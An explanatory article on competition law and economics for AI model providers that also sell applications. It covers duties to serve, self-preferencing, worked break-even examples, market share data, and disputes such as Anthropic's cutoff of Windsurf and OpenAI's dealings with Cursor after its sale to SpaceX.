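# Non-Discrimination and Interoperability Rules for AI Model Platforms

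## How AI model providers came to compete with their customers

Non-discrimination and interoperability rules for AI model platforms limit how a company that controls access to AI may treat the firms that depend on it. Some of these legal duties are already in force, but many are still proposals. A duty to serve requires the company to supply a customer, even a rival, unless it has an accepted reason to refuse. A non-discrimination duty requires it to give comparable customers, and its own products, the same terms. An interoperability duty requires it to let other companies' products connect to its own. Companies in this position include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and Meta. Each controls something that other businesses need to offer AI products, and each also offers its own. Most of the disputes date from 2025 or later, when AI model makers moved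 into coding tools, legal software and other products that their customers were already selling.

### How an AI product is put together

An AI product has four layers: chips, cloud computing, a foundation model and an application. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, uses ChatGPT as an example. The chatbot is the application, and it runs on OpenAI's GPT models. These are foundation models, which are large AI models that a company trains on broad data and that developers can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI trained them largely on Nvidia's chips, in Microsoft's data centres.

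Stucke and Ezrachi argue in *Antitrust & AI supply chains* that in a competitive market, every layer would have several rivals and no firm would work on more than one. The AI industry is far from this. Google designs chips, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. Amazon and Microsoft also work on all four layers. OpenAI and Anthropic make models and applications but depend on larger companies for chips and computing, and several of those companies own stakes in them. Few software markets would meet Stucke and Ezrachi's standard, so it works better as an ideal than as a threshold for intervention.

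Application developers depend more on a model's maker when only the maker holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. The makers of closed-weight models, such as Claude and GPT-5, do not release the weights, so developers have to buy access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. With an open-weight model, developers can download the weights and run them on any suitable machine. The maker then has no technical means of slowing them down, though Ramzanali and Rajan point out that licence terms could still favour some users over others.

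### One request from a coding tool

Suppose a programmer asks Cursor, a coding tool from an independent company, to fix a failing test. Cursor bundles the instruction with the relevant source files and a list of actions the model can take, such as reading another file or rerunning the test. It adds the name of the model version to use, such as one of the Claude models, and a key that identifies Cursor's account, then sends the bundle to Anthropic's API.

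Anthropic's servers first check the key and stop there if Anthropic has closed the account. Next they count the request against the account's rate limits, which cap how many requests and how much text a customer may send per minute. A request within the limits waits for free computing capacity, and Anthropic decides whose requests go first. The model then produces its answer. Cursor chose the model version by name, but Anthropic decides which versions exist, who gets new ones early and when to withdraw old ones.

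The answer is often only an instruction to open a second file. Cursor's software opens it and sends a new, longer request. This loop may repeat dozens of times before the test passes. Anthropic charges for every pass by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) gives the list price of a million output tokens on 17 July 2026 as $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, $25 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 for Claude Mythos 5. A repair that took 400,000 output tokens on Opus 4.8 would cost Cursor $10, before any charge for input. PitchBook adds that the price per token is almost no guide to the cost of a task, which depends mostly on the number of loops and failures. A provider could therefore raise a rival's costs without changing its list prices, by supplying a slower or slightly weaker model that needs more attempts.

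Ramzanali and Rajan group these powers under access, latency (delay), cost and quality of service. They also say that a customer may never be able to prove throttling, unlike the use of a "kill switch", which everyone notices.

The provider also receives the programmer's code and the instructions that Cursor's engineers wrote to steer the model, and it can see from the volume of traffic which products are growing. Contracts may limit how long the provider keeps this material and what it does with it. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest, by analogy with other platforms, that providers could use customers' data to copy their products, but they document no case of this in AI.

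When the same programmer uses Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, the request takes much the same route, but Anthropic supplies both the tool and the model. The model's price and rate limits become internal matters. Safety restrictions can also differ between a provider's own applications and those of its customers. 龙's *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information from August 2026, notes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened its Fable model on cybersecurity tasks for outside users, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to apply such restrictions when it runs a model inside its own applications.

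### Three kinds of platform

A model offered through an API is one kind of platform an AI company may run, and application developers such as Cursor depend on it.

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can be platforms too, because other businesses want to reach users through them. Beliūnas (2026), in *Build Where AI Labs Can't Follow*, a newsletter for founders and investors, notes that the model companies now run app stores and offer connectors to popular business software. A travel site or an accounting program may then depend on OpenAI to list it, and on the assistant to pick it when a user wants a hotel or an invoice, even though it buys no model from OpenAI.

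The remaining kind is the device or messaging service through which assistants reach people, such as an Android phone or WhatsApp. Rival makers of assistants depend on the owners of these products. Google controls Android and offers its own assistant, Gemini, on it. Meta has built its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. The owner can decide which assistant responds to a button or a spoken phrase, which phone functions an assistant may use, and what a rival has to pay.

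A company can be powerful on one of these platforms and dependent on another. OpenAI supplies GPT models to developers but depends on Meta to let ChatGPT reach people on WhatsApp. A company's view of access rules may well change with its position, and evidence of power over phones does not establish whether a company has power over models.

### Suppliers that became rivals

Model providers' dual role as supplier and competitor is clearest in coding. Cursor built its business largely on Anthropic's models and was one of Anthropic's best customers. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code and began selling to the same programmers. By March 2026, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot had roughly equal shares and together held over 70% of the market. Spending has since shifted toward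 the model companies. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts annual business spending on their own coding agents at $24 billion, up from $1 billion a year before, and spending on everyone else's at $10 billion. The model companies' share of this spending rose from a little over a fifth to about 70%.

Those numbers show that the firms selling the essential input, AI models, now also sell most of the finished products. On their own, they aren't evidence that these firms competed unfairly. The independents' sales almost tripled in the same year, and Claude Code may simply have been the better product.

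OpenAI and Google also compete with their customers. OpenAI sells GPT models to developers and competes with many of them through ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Its startup fund has also invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, so OpenAI has a reason to favour Harvey over rival companies. Google sells access to Gemini and offers Gemini Code Assist and a range of business applications.

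This competition has spread beyond coding. In February 2026 Anthropic released legal and financial tools, and shares in the information companies RELX and Thomson Reuters fell. In June PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described the same pressure on firms that build industry tools on Anthropic's models. Anthropic now also has a product that competes with the design company Canva, an API customer. On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed to go public, Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from "time to time"* (2026) quoted the company as saying it may compete with such startups in "select categories". Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, had earlier called competition with API customers a "delicate question for all of the labs". In June 2025 Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI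 was reportedly about to buy.

Brookings argues that model companies moved into applications because they had to make their profit there. In its account, the leading models were converging, so selling access to them was becoming a commodity business, while data centre costs kept rising. J.P. Morgan estimated that investors would need $650 billion of AI revenue a year to earn a 10% return.

The commodity half of that argument looks weaker in late 2026 than it did in March. Businesses pay an average of about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones, according to Menlo's report, as cited in 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), yet closed models still take nearly all the money. Buyers rarely pay five times the price for a commodity. Still, the applications market is large enough to give model providers a reason to enter it, whatever their margin on models. The price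 gap also matters for the case for regulation. Brookings was reassured by convergence because a developer whom Anthropic cut off could switch to an equally capable model from OpenAI or Google. If the best model is worth that much more to customers, losing it hurts them more.

### The size of the market and who holds it

The most widely cited figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is an investor in Anthropic. Menlo puts business spending on AI at $177 billion in September 2026, up from $33 billion a year earlier. According to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the report, the $177 billion is an annualised rate, and the survey behind the report covered about 400 American decision-makers. The figure includes spending on applications as well as models. Ramzanali and Rajan, and later Brookings, treated Menlo's earlier total of $37 billion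 for 2025 as the size of the market for models, but Menlo Ventures (2025) had attributed more than half of that total to applications.

For models sold to businesses, Menlo's successive reports give these shares:

| Date | What Menlo measured | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Use | – | 50% | – |
| Mid-2025 | Use | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| End of 2025 | API spending | 40% | 27% | 21% |
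| September 2026 | API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |

The first two rows are only roughly comparable with the last two because the measure changed. Even so, OpenAI lost half its share in under two years, and Google lost more than half its share in about nine months.

Other estimates rank the providers differently. A somewhat older survey, in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, gave OpenAI about 56% of business spending. Of 162 companies that named their main platform for building AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) in August 2026, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic, according to Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers in April 2026,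 based on data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. By August, Kitson (2026) reported the opposite trend in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A provider with fewer customers can still receive more spending if each customer spends more. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is also a reason to treat Menlo's 55% figure as one estimate among several.

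The ranking changes within months, but in Menlo's data the top three's combined share of API spending rose from 88% to 95% over the same nine months. Some argue that a leader who may be overtaken at the next release has to treat customers well to keep them. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the result may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its lead while it lasts, and a few months may be long enough to ruin a startup. Neither side has much data yet, and the answer probably depends on how quickly a developer can change models.

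Some developers are preparing to rely less on the providers they compete with. Cursor has built on a Chinese open-weight model, and Harvey has started training models. Open-weight models now account for 19% of American businesses' AI use, up from 11%, but only 4% of their AI spending. Adapting a model takes skill, however. Only 10% of the AI developers in Menlo's survey train models further for their own purposes, and nine in ten of those developers rely on outside help.

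### Where the proposals came from

Proposals to regulate this relationship predate the disputes. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek's 2023 paper for the Brookings Institution, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, found a "strong tendency towards market concentration" in foundation models, which cost a great deal to develop but little to run for each additional customer. They wanted regulation to keep the market contestable, so that newcomers could challenge the leaders, and to hold the models to quality standards.

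Eleven days later, on 18 September 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published seven principles for the same market in *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. They included continuing access to key inputs, freedom to switch between models or use several, and "fair dealing". In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman linked concentration among model providers to high prices, self-preferencing and harm to the firms that build on the models. Their remedies included non-discrimination rules. Outside AI, English courts have imposed a similar duty on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century, and American regulators have applied one to telephone and broadband companies.

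On 23 July 2024, the competition authorities of the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States addressed the issue in their *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They named three risks: concentrated control of inputs such as chips and data, the extension of existing market power into AI, and partnerships that let large firms absorb or steer their challengers. They endorsed fair dealing, interoperability and choice, and promised to examine closely any claim that interoperability necessarily weakens privacy or security. The statement created no new duties, and each authority kept its own powers and law. In January 2026, Ramzanali and Rajan went further and drafted a neutrality law for model providers.

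The CMA's early principles include fair dealing, which rules out "anti-competitive self-preferencing". This wording allows that some self-preferencing may be harmless or even useful, but the CMA's list of principles gives no test for telling the two kinds apart.

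## What self-preferencing is and when it harms competition

A platform is self-preferencing when it treats its own products better than comparable products from rivals that depend on the platform. Anthropic, for example, would be self-preferencing if its servers answered requests from Claude Code ahead of the same requests from Cursor. A preference can meet this definition without harming competition. The CMA's principles left open whether a given preference harms competition, which depends mostly on what the provider gains from it and how the rival can respond.

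### Self-preferencing and its neighbours

People often use "self-preferencing" for any advantage that a large company gives itself. Several of these practices need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

| Practice | What the provider does | Example from coding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preferencing | Supplies rivals, but on worse terms than its own product gets | Cursor's requests wait while Claude Code's go first |
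| Refusal to supply | Does not supply the rival at all | Anthropic closes Cursor's account |
| Margin squeeze | Leaves too small a gap between the input's price and its own product's price | Claude Code sells for less than Cursor's model bill plus its other costs |
| Tying | Makes customers take one product to get another | Only Claude Code subscribers may buy API access |
| Vertical integration | Owns both the input and the finished product | Anthropic makes both Claude and Claude Code |

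Refusal to supply resembles self-preferencing, since a provider that closes Cursor's account still supplies its own tool. But a provider can end a refusal only by supplying the rival, while it can end unequal treatment by slowing down its own product. A margin squeeze can happen even if every customer pays the same API price. Vertical integration gives a company the opportunity for all these practices but is not itself one of them.

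In *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, a report for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) also count it as self-preferencing when a provider gives its best models only to favoured outside developers. Under the narrower definition used here, that is discrimination between customers, unless the provider has a stake in the favoured firm, as OpenAI's startup fund has in Harvey. A non-discrimination duty would cover the practice under either definition.

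They also treat product integration as a separate practice, in which a company builds an AI service into an existing product and gives outsiders no equal chance to do the same. Meta's assistant inside WhatsApp fits that description. They point out that it is often unclear whether an outsider could have supplied the feature at all. Phone makers once added cameras, for example, and few people now think of the phone camera as a separate product whose suppliers were shut out of the market.

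### A model trained with its own coding tool

Joint training is a harder case. Suppose a provider trains its next model inside its own coding tool, so that the model practises with that tool's commands for opening files and running tests. Before the training, the model repaired 75 of 100 bugs whether it was working in the provider's tool or in Cursor. Afterwards, it repairs 90 when working in the provider's tool and still 75 in Cursor. Cursor buys the same model that the provider's tool uses, at the same price and speed as before.

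The definition compares the provider's treatment of Cursor with its treatment of its own tool, so the fact that Cursor is treated no worse than last year doesn't settle the matter. If past treatment were the benchmark, a provider could keep every future improvement to itself without its conduct counting as self-preferencing. Requiring equal results would be too strict, because the provider would have to make its model work equally well in every tool, including badly built ones, or give up the 15 extra repairs.

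A more workable test is whether a rival that copied the design of the provider's tool would get the same 90 repairs through the API. If it would, the provider is supplying everyone with the same thing, and the advantage comes from integration. If it wouldn't, perhaps because the provider keeps the command format secret or reserves a special version of the model for itself, the provider is self-preferencing by withholding something that its own product receives. A provider also gives its own tool a head start if its engineers knew the format six months before launch, even if it publishes everything on launch day.

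The test isn't perfect, because joint training can deepen a rival's dependence on a provider even when the provider withholds nothing. A rival that rebuilds its product around one provider's commands may find other companies' models harder to use afterwards. A rule against self-preferencing wouldn't cover that effect.

### Why excluding a rival may gain nothing

Chicago school economists made the classic argument for doubting that self-preferencing harms competition, which is that a supply chain holds only one monopoly profit. A company that controls an essential input can collect all of that profit through the input's price, so it doesn't need to take over the next stage as well.

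For example, suppose a coding task needs $2 of computing to run the model and $3 of application work, and programmers will pay $10 for it. A provider that does both jobs earns $5. If the provider has the only model good enough for the task, and independent tools can also do the application work for $3, it can charge them $7 for the model call. The tools then break even at $10, and the provider still earns $5 without building an application. If one of the tools can do the work for $2, the provider can charge it $8 and earn $6, which is $1 more per task than it would earn by excluding that tool.

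On this view, a provider competes with its own customers because it is better at the work, and its rivals fail for the same reason. The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that the provider can charge $7 and that each task is a single sale with no effect on later ones. Excluding rivals can be profitable when either assumption fails.

### When exclusion pays: the 40% example

Rivals might instead pay $4 for the model call because competing models, a long contract or a regulator holds the price down. The provider then earns $2 on a task that reaches it through a rival's tool, but still earns $5 on a task it sells for $10 in its own application.

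If the provider cuts the rival off, it loses $2 on every task the rival used to send. It gains $5 on each of those tasks that moves to its own application. The cutoff therefore pays only if more than 40% of the lost tasks move there, because $2 divided by $5 is 0.4. In general, the break-even share is the profit per task on the API divided by the profit per task in the provider's own product:

break-even share = (API price − computing cost) ÷ (own product's price − computing cost − application cost)

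With the other numbers unchanged, the API price makes a large difference.

| Price of the model call | Profit per task from a rival | Share that must move for a cutoff to pay |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $1.00 | more than 20% |
| $4.00 | $2.00 | more than 40% |
| $5.50 | $3.50 | more than 70% |
| $7.00 | $5.00 | more than 100%, so never |

The last row is the single-monopoly-profit result. The first row shows a risk for regulators. Forcing down the price of API access makes each rival's business less valuable to the provider, which gives the provider more reason to exclude rivals. A price cap could therefore lead to more exclusion unless regulators also check the speed and quality of access.

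Easy switching protects the rival because the provider can capture fewer of its tasks by cutting it off. Suppose a tool sends the provider 100 tasks and the provider cuts off its access. If the tool has no other model to use, it closes, and perhaps 70 of the tasks move to the provider's application while 30 go elsewhere. The provider gains $350 and loses $200, for a net gain of $150. If the tool can instead switch to another company's model and keep 60 of its tasks, only 40 leave, and at the same rate 28 of them reach the provider. The provider then gains $140 and still loses $200, for a net loss of $60.

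Suppose the provider instead slows the tool down, and this drives away 20 tasks, of which 14 move to the provider's application. The provider still earns $2 on each of the other 80. It gains $70 from the 14 tasks and loses $40 from the 20. A company that would lose money by openly cutting off the tool could therefore still profit from quietly slowing it down, provided that the tool's developer doesn't notice and take the remaining 80 tasks to another supplier.

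Nobody outside these companies knows the real margins. If the provider sold its own tool at $8, it would earn only $3 per task, and the break-even share would rise to 67%. Heavily discounted subscriptions could raise that share further, at least until the discounts end.

### How easily developers can switch

Several recent papers address how many tasks a tool could still perform after a cutoff. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) describes routing software that lets a developer send requests to different companies' models through one interface. Where this software works well, a single provider has little to gain from treating developers badly. It helps less when a developer has built its product around one model's features or has trained the model further.

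*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an alternative supplier can help even customers who never use it. It cites industry reports that prices from the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek have been the reference point for API prices in China since early 2025, including for developers who stayed with other suppliers. The paper also predicts that model companies will keep earning money from the parts around the model, such as stored memory. MCP, a shared protocol for connecting models to tools and data, makes it easier to change models, but sign-in and model selection still partly depend on the provider.

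By using a model, a developer also learns where it fails and which instructions work, and much of that knowledge may be useless with another model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on this form of lock-in. In the paper's economic model, when this learning matters enough, a provider may charge a low fee at first so that the developer gains experience and stays.

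A developer that is technically ready to switch providers still needs one with spare capacity. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that another provider's computing capacity may be limited, so the cost of serving one more large customer could rise sharply. If Anthropic closed the account of a tool as large as Cursor, a rival with an equally good model might not be able to handle millions of extra requests that day.

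There is little data on how often developers switch providers. The large swings in providers' shares of API spending suggest that developers do switch, but the market is growing so fast that new customers could account for much of the change.

### Protecting the model business and learning from users

A provider may also accept a loss today to prevent a larger one later. A coding tool with enough users can send each request to whichever model is cheapest, which forces model companies to compete on price. It can also train its own model. This threat is real, since Cursor and Harvey have both taken steps to rely less on their suppliers, as described above. In the example, a provider might reasonably accept losing $60 on every hundred tasks to keep such a company small.

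Microsoft's conduct toward Netscape in the 1990s is the best-known precedent. Netscape's browser competed with Microsoft's, but the greater danger to Microsoft was that programs might one day run in the browser and no longer require Windows. American courts found that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly. A model provider that adopts this strategy takes a risk, though, because a toolmaker that fears losing access has a strong reason to train its own model sooner.

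User data gives the provider another motive to favor its own application. In a coding tool, the operator sees which suggestions programmers keep and which they delete, which Xu and colleagues give as an example of information that helps a company adapt a model. If the provider values this data at $1 per task, a task in its own application is worth $6, and the break-even share falls from 40% to 33%. Stucke and Ezrachi describe how such advantages can grow, since better data attracts users, who supply more data.

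This motive can also work in the rival's favour. A provider that cuts Cursor off loses whatever it could learn from Cursor's traffic, and if its contract lets it use that traffic, keeping Cursor as a customer might be worth more than replacing it. There is some evidence that suppliers value this kind of information. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. At least one of the cloud companies had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. The cloud companies also learn how popular rival models are by hosting them. This evidence concerns cloud companies and their AI partners, so it doesn't establish that model providers use application developers' data in the same way.

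### What the formal models add

Besanson turns the trade-off in the 40% example into a model of a provider that sells API access and runs a competing application. The provider chooses how good a service to give rivals, counting speed, reliability and available features. It compares the customers it would win by serving them worse with the API revenue it would lose as they leave. The resulting difference between the quality it gives itself and the quality it gives a rival is:

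gap = (1/γ) × [α · m · S · (1 − S + s) − p · ρ · η / q]

The first term in the brackets is the business the provider can win. It grows with α, the part of an application's quality that depends on the model service, and with m, the provider's profit margin on its own application. S is the market share of the provider's application, and s is the share of each rival. The second term is the API revenue at risk, where p is the API price, ρ is the chance that a rival operates on the platform, η is how strongly rivals react to worse service, and q is the quality they receive. γ measures how quickly costs rise with quality. The provider discriminates when the first term exceeds the second.

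The model gives the same main results as the simple example. A high margin on the provider's own application encourages discrimination, while a high API price and rivals who leave readily discourage it. Besanson expects these effects to keep the same direction if the model's technical assumptions change. A bigger limitation is that the model has only one provider, so it includes a rival's option to move to OpenAI or Google only indirectly, through η.

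Besanson also puts the gap at about 0.27 for Google and 0.20 for OpenAI, on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures deserve little weight because Besanson describes them as a comparison of risks rather than estimates, many of the inputs are judgements, and the figures don't follow from the formula. With Besanson's own inputs for Google (α of 0.80, a margin of 0.40, 20 rivals and γ of 1), the gap cannot exceed about 0.08, whatever the market shares.

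Besanson expects almost no discrimination in Anthropic's consumer business, because about 80% of the company's revenue came from businesses and the API, and degrading service to those customers would put most of its income at risk. The incentive to discriminate is stronger in coding, where Claude Code competes with Anthropic's own customers, but as of April 2026 Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. The incentive could grow as more coding revenue comes from providers' own tools and less from selling access to independent ones.

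One extension covers a provider that treats rivals equally while they are deciding where to build, then worsens the service once leaving would be expensive. It can keep worsening the service until a rival would be just as well off switching. In July 2025, Meyers and Bourreau found limited evidence of a related pattern among makers of open models. Since then, as Xu and colleagues note, Meta has moved from its downloadable Llama models to Muse Spark, which it launched in 2026 without releasing the weights. That is one case, and Meta may have had other reasons for the change.

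A provider can also benefit from strong competition among its customers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models application companies that pay a provider both to adapt its AI model and to run it. In this setting, the provider's profit always rises when the companies compete harder on quality. It can fall when they compete harder on price, because they spend less on adapting the AI model and so use it less.

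### How one cloud company allocated scarce chips

All of these calculations assume that the provider can serve everyone, but AI companies have often been short of computing power. The FTC staff report includes evidence of how a supplier rationed it. Most AI models run on chips called GPUs. One cloud company wrote in an internal document that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who received steep discounts, and it linked these arrangements to hoarding. In 2023 a cloud company also wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips in short bursts and could not commit to long contracts.

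The FTC concealed the companies' names. Its staff did not find that any of them had favoured its own products, or judge whether anyone had broken the law. The documents do show that small AI developers went short of chips while large customers got both chips and discounts. A non-discrimination duty might not have helped the small developers much, because a supplier could argue that a startup wanting a week of computing is not in a similar position to a company that commits to years of it.

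The staff worried more that a cloud company that owns part of an AI developer could later limit the chips available to that developer's competitors. The same concern applies to a model provider with its own application, especially when computing is scarce. In the 40% example, cutting off a rival costs the provider $2 per task because the computing then stands idle. If other customers are waiting, the provider can sell them that computing and lose nothing. If those customers are users of its own application, it earns $5 instead of $2, even if none of the rival's users switch. During a shortage, a provider may therefore harm a rival by putting its own product first, even if it doesn't plan to exclude anyone.

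Large buyers protect themselves against this by contract. The report describes at least one partnership in which an AI developer could not release a new model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud, or keep substantially better models on its own service to attract customers. The partner had billions of dollars to offer in return for this private non-discrimination duty, but few application developers can bargain for one.

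### Efficiency against lost innovation

Integration has benefits, and the simplest comes from removing the markup on model calls. Suppose a coding tool could make a second call to check its own repair, which would be worth $3 to the programmer. The call costs the provider $2 to run, so the provider's own tool includes the check. An independent tool would have to pay $4 for the call, so it leaves the check out. The provider's users get a better product because the same company makes the model and the tool.

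Xu and colleagues show how the same effect can arise through investment. In their numerical illustration, an application developer earns 5 on each unit of use and pays the provider up to 2.5. If the two companies merge, the application side keeps the full 5 and, at the same level of openness, invests twice as much in adapting the model as a separate developer paying 2.5. The experience it gains then makes later improvements cheaper.

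However, the merged company stays with its own model even when a competitor's would suit the work better. Xu and colleagues find that the merger benefits society when experience with one model is valuable enough, and can do harm when it isn't. Letting the merged company use outside models for part of its work reduces any loss. These findings support integration in some conditions, but they don't justify excluding rivals, because the economic model includes only one application developer and so cannot measure the harm to an independent tool that loses access.

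That harm includes products that rivals never build. In Besanson's model, a developer that receives worse service sells less and so invests less in its own part of the product. Its users are harmed by both the worse service and the lower investment. Besanson values the total loss at $35 billion to $95 billion a year, but this range depends on an assumed loss of $8 to $25 per user, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. Stucke and Ezrachi are more concerned about which kinds of innovation survive, because a powerful company can encourage improvements that support its own business and hold back those that threaten it. A tool that picks the cheapest model for each request is an obvious example of what such a company might hold back.

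These benefits and harms mostly come from different conduct. Joint training and removing the internal markup improve the provider's own product, while delaying a rival's requests improves nothing unless capacity is short. A rule could therefore forbid deliberate degradation and secret interfaces with little loss of efficiency. A rule that stopped a provider from making its own tool work better would be harder to justify.

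Meyers and Bourreau would rather leave even this to case-by-case competition law. They argue that self-preferencing usually does no harm where customers have effective alternatives, and that fixed rules suit markets with an entrenched leader. They saw no such leader in AI models. Amazon and Microsoft were among their project's supporters, though according to the report neither is responsible for its contents. The condition about alternatives is sound and matches the arithmetic of switching. Applying it means checking that an alternative performs well enough on a coding tool's work and has the capacity to take over when the tool needs it, not just counting model companies.

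## Cutting off a customer that competes

In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude. The coding tool could still offer other companies' models, but some users left anyway. Supporters of a duty to serve now use the dispute as their main example.

### What the duty adds to equal treatment

Under a duty to serve, a provider must supply any customer that will pay the going price and follow the ordinary rules, even a competitor. The provider may refuse only for a reason the law accepts, and it must show that the reason applies.

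A non-discrimination duty gives weaker protection against a cutoff than a duty to serve, because it only requires a provider to treat similar customers alike. Anthropic could argue that a company about to join OpenAI is not in a similar position to its other customers, so refusing it isn't discrimination. A provider could also withdraw a model from all outside customers at once, then argue that none of them has worse terms than any other. But a provider could comply with a duty to serve by offering access at fifty times the normal price, so that duty also needs a rule about terms.

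Proposals differ on which reasons a provider may have for refusing a customer. The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted covers access as well as price and speed, but it would let providers refuse customers for unlawful activity, for AI work on behalf of adversarial nations, and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, argue that a provider shouldn't cut off a customer for competing with it elsewhere. Read literally, this bans only one motive. A provider with several motives could name a different one, and the customer would have to prove the real one from outside the company.

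### The Windsurf dispute

By April 2025 Windsurf's revenue was running at $100 million a year, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for $3 billion. On 5 May the press reported that the two companies had reached a deal, though neither announced one. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude was ending.

According to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said publicly that the company had less than five days' notice and was losing nearly all of its "first-party capacity" for the Claude 3 models, meaning computing it bought directly from Anthropic. Windsurf could buy some access to Claude through other companies that run the model, but not enough to replace what it had lost, and it warned its users of short-term shortages. The American Bazaar quotes Mohan as saying that Windsurf had "wanted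 to pay them for the full capacity". Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports of frustrated users, some of whom moved to rival tools.

Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said it was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice became public, co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf was the main reason and limited computing capacity was another, though Anthropic expected new infrastructure from Amazon to ease the shortage.

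Kaplan's remark explains why Anthropic chose Windsurf, whereas the shortage explains only why it might have had to cut somebody off. Van Klinken (2025) pointed out at the time, in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, that Windsurf was still independent as far as anyone outside knew. Ramzanali and Rajan add that Anthropic had a further incentive because Windsurf competed with Claude Code. They are right about the incentive, but Anthropic's public statements didn't mention Claude Code, and there is no direct evidence that it drove the decision.

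OpenAI never completed the purchase that had led Anthropic to cut Windsurf off, partly because Windsurf worried about how OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would affect its product. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to hire Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders and to license its technology. Cognition, which makes another coding agent, bought the rest of the company days later. By November 2025 Windsurf offered more than 20 models, and its default model was based on Claude.

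### OpenAI, SpaceX and the Cursor contract

In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude Code. In January 2026, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic restricted the use of Claude inside Cursor by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI was Cursor's customer rather than Anthropic's, so a duty owed only to direct customers wouldn't have covered it.

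Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported in April that Musk's SpaceX, which had recently merged with xAI, could buy Cursor later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete. Cursor now belonged to a company that trains its own models, called Grok, and Cursor expected to build stronger models with SpaceX's computing power.

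Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, about eleven weeks, but withheld its next model, Astra, from the start.

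The cutoff would have ended Cursor's supply contract with OpenAI. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by supplying their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (2026).

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement. The tool, renamed Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement adds stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. This suggests that OpenAI could protect itself without cutting SpaceX off, which counts against treating distrust of a customer as sufficient reason for a cutoff. But OpenAI might not have obtained those protections if it couldn't have threatened to leave.

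### Contracts that forbid competing models

The violation Musk admitted was distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, and OpenAI says xAI's terms are similar. Anthropic's commercial terms have gone further, barring customers from using its services to build a competing product or service without its approval.

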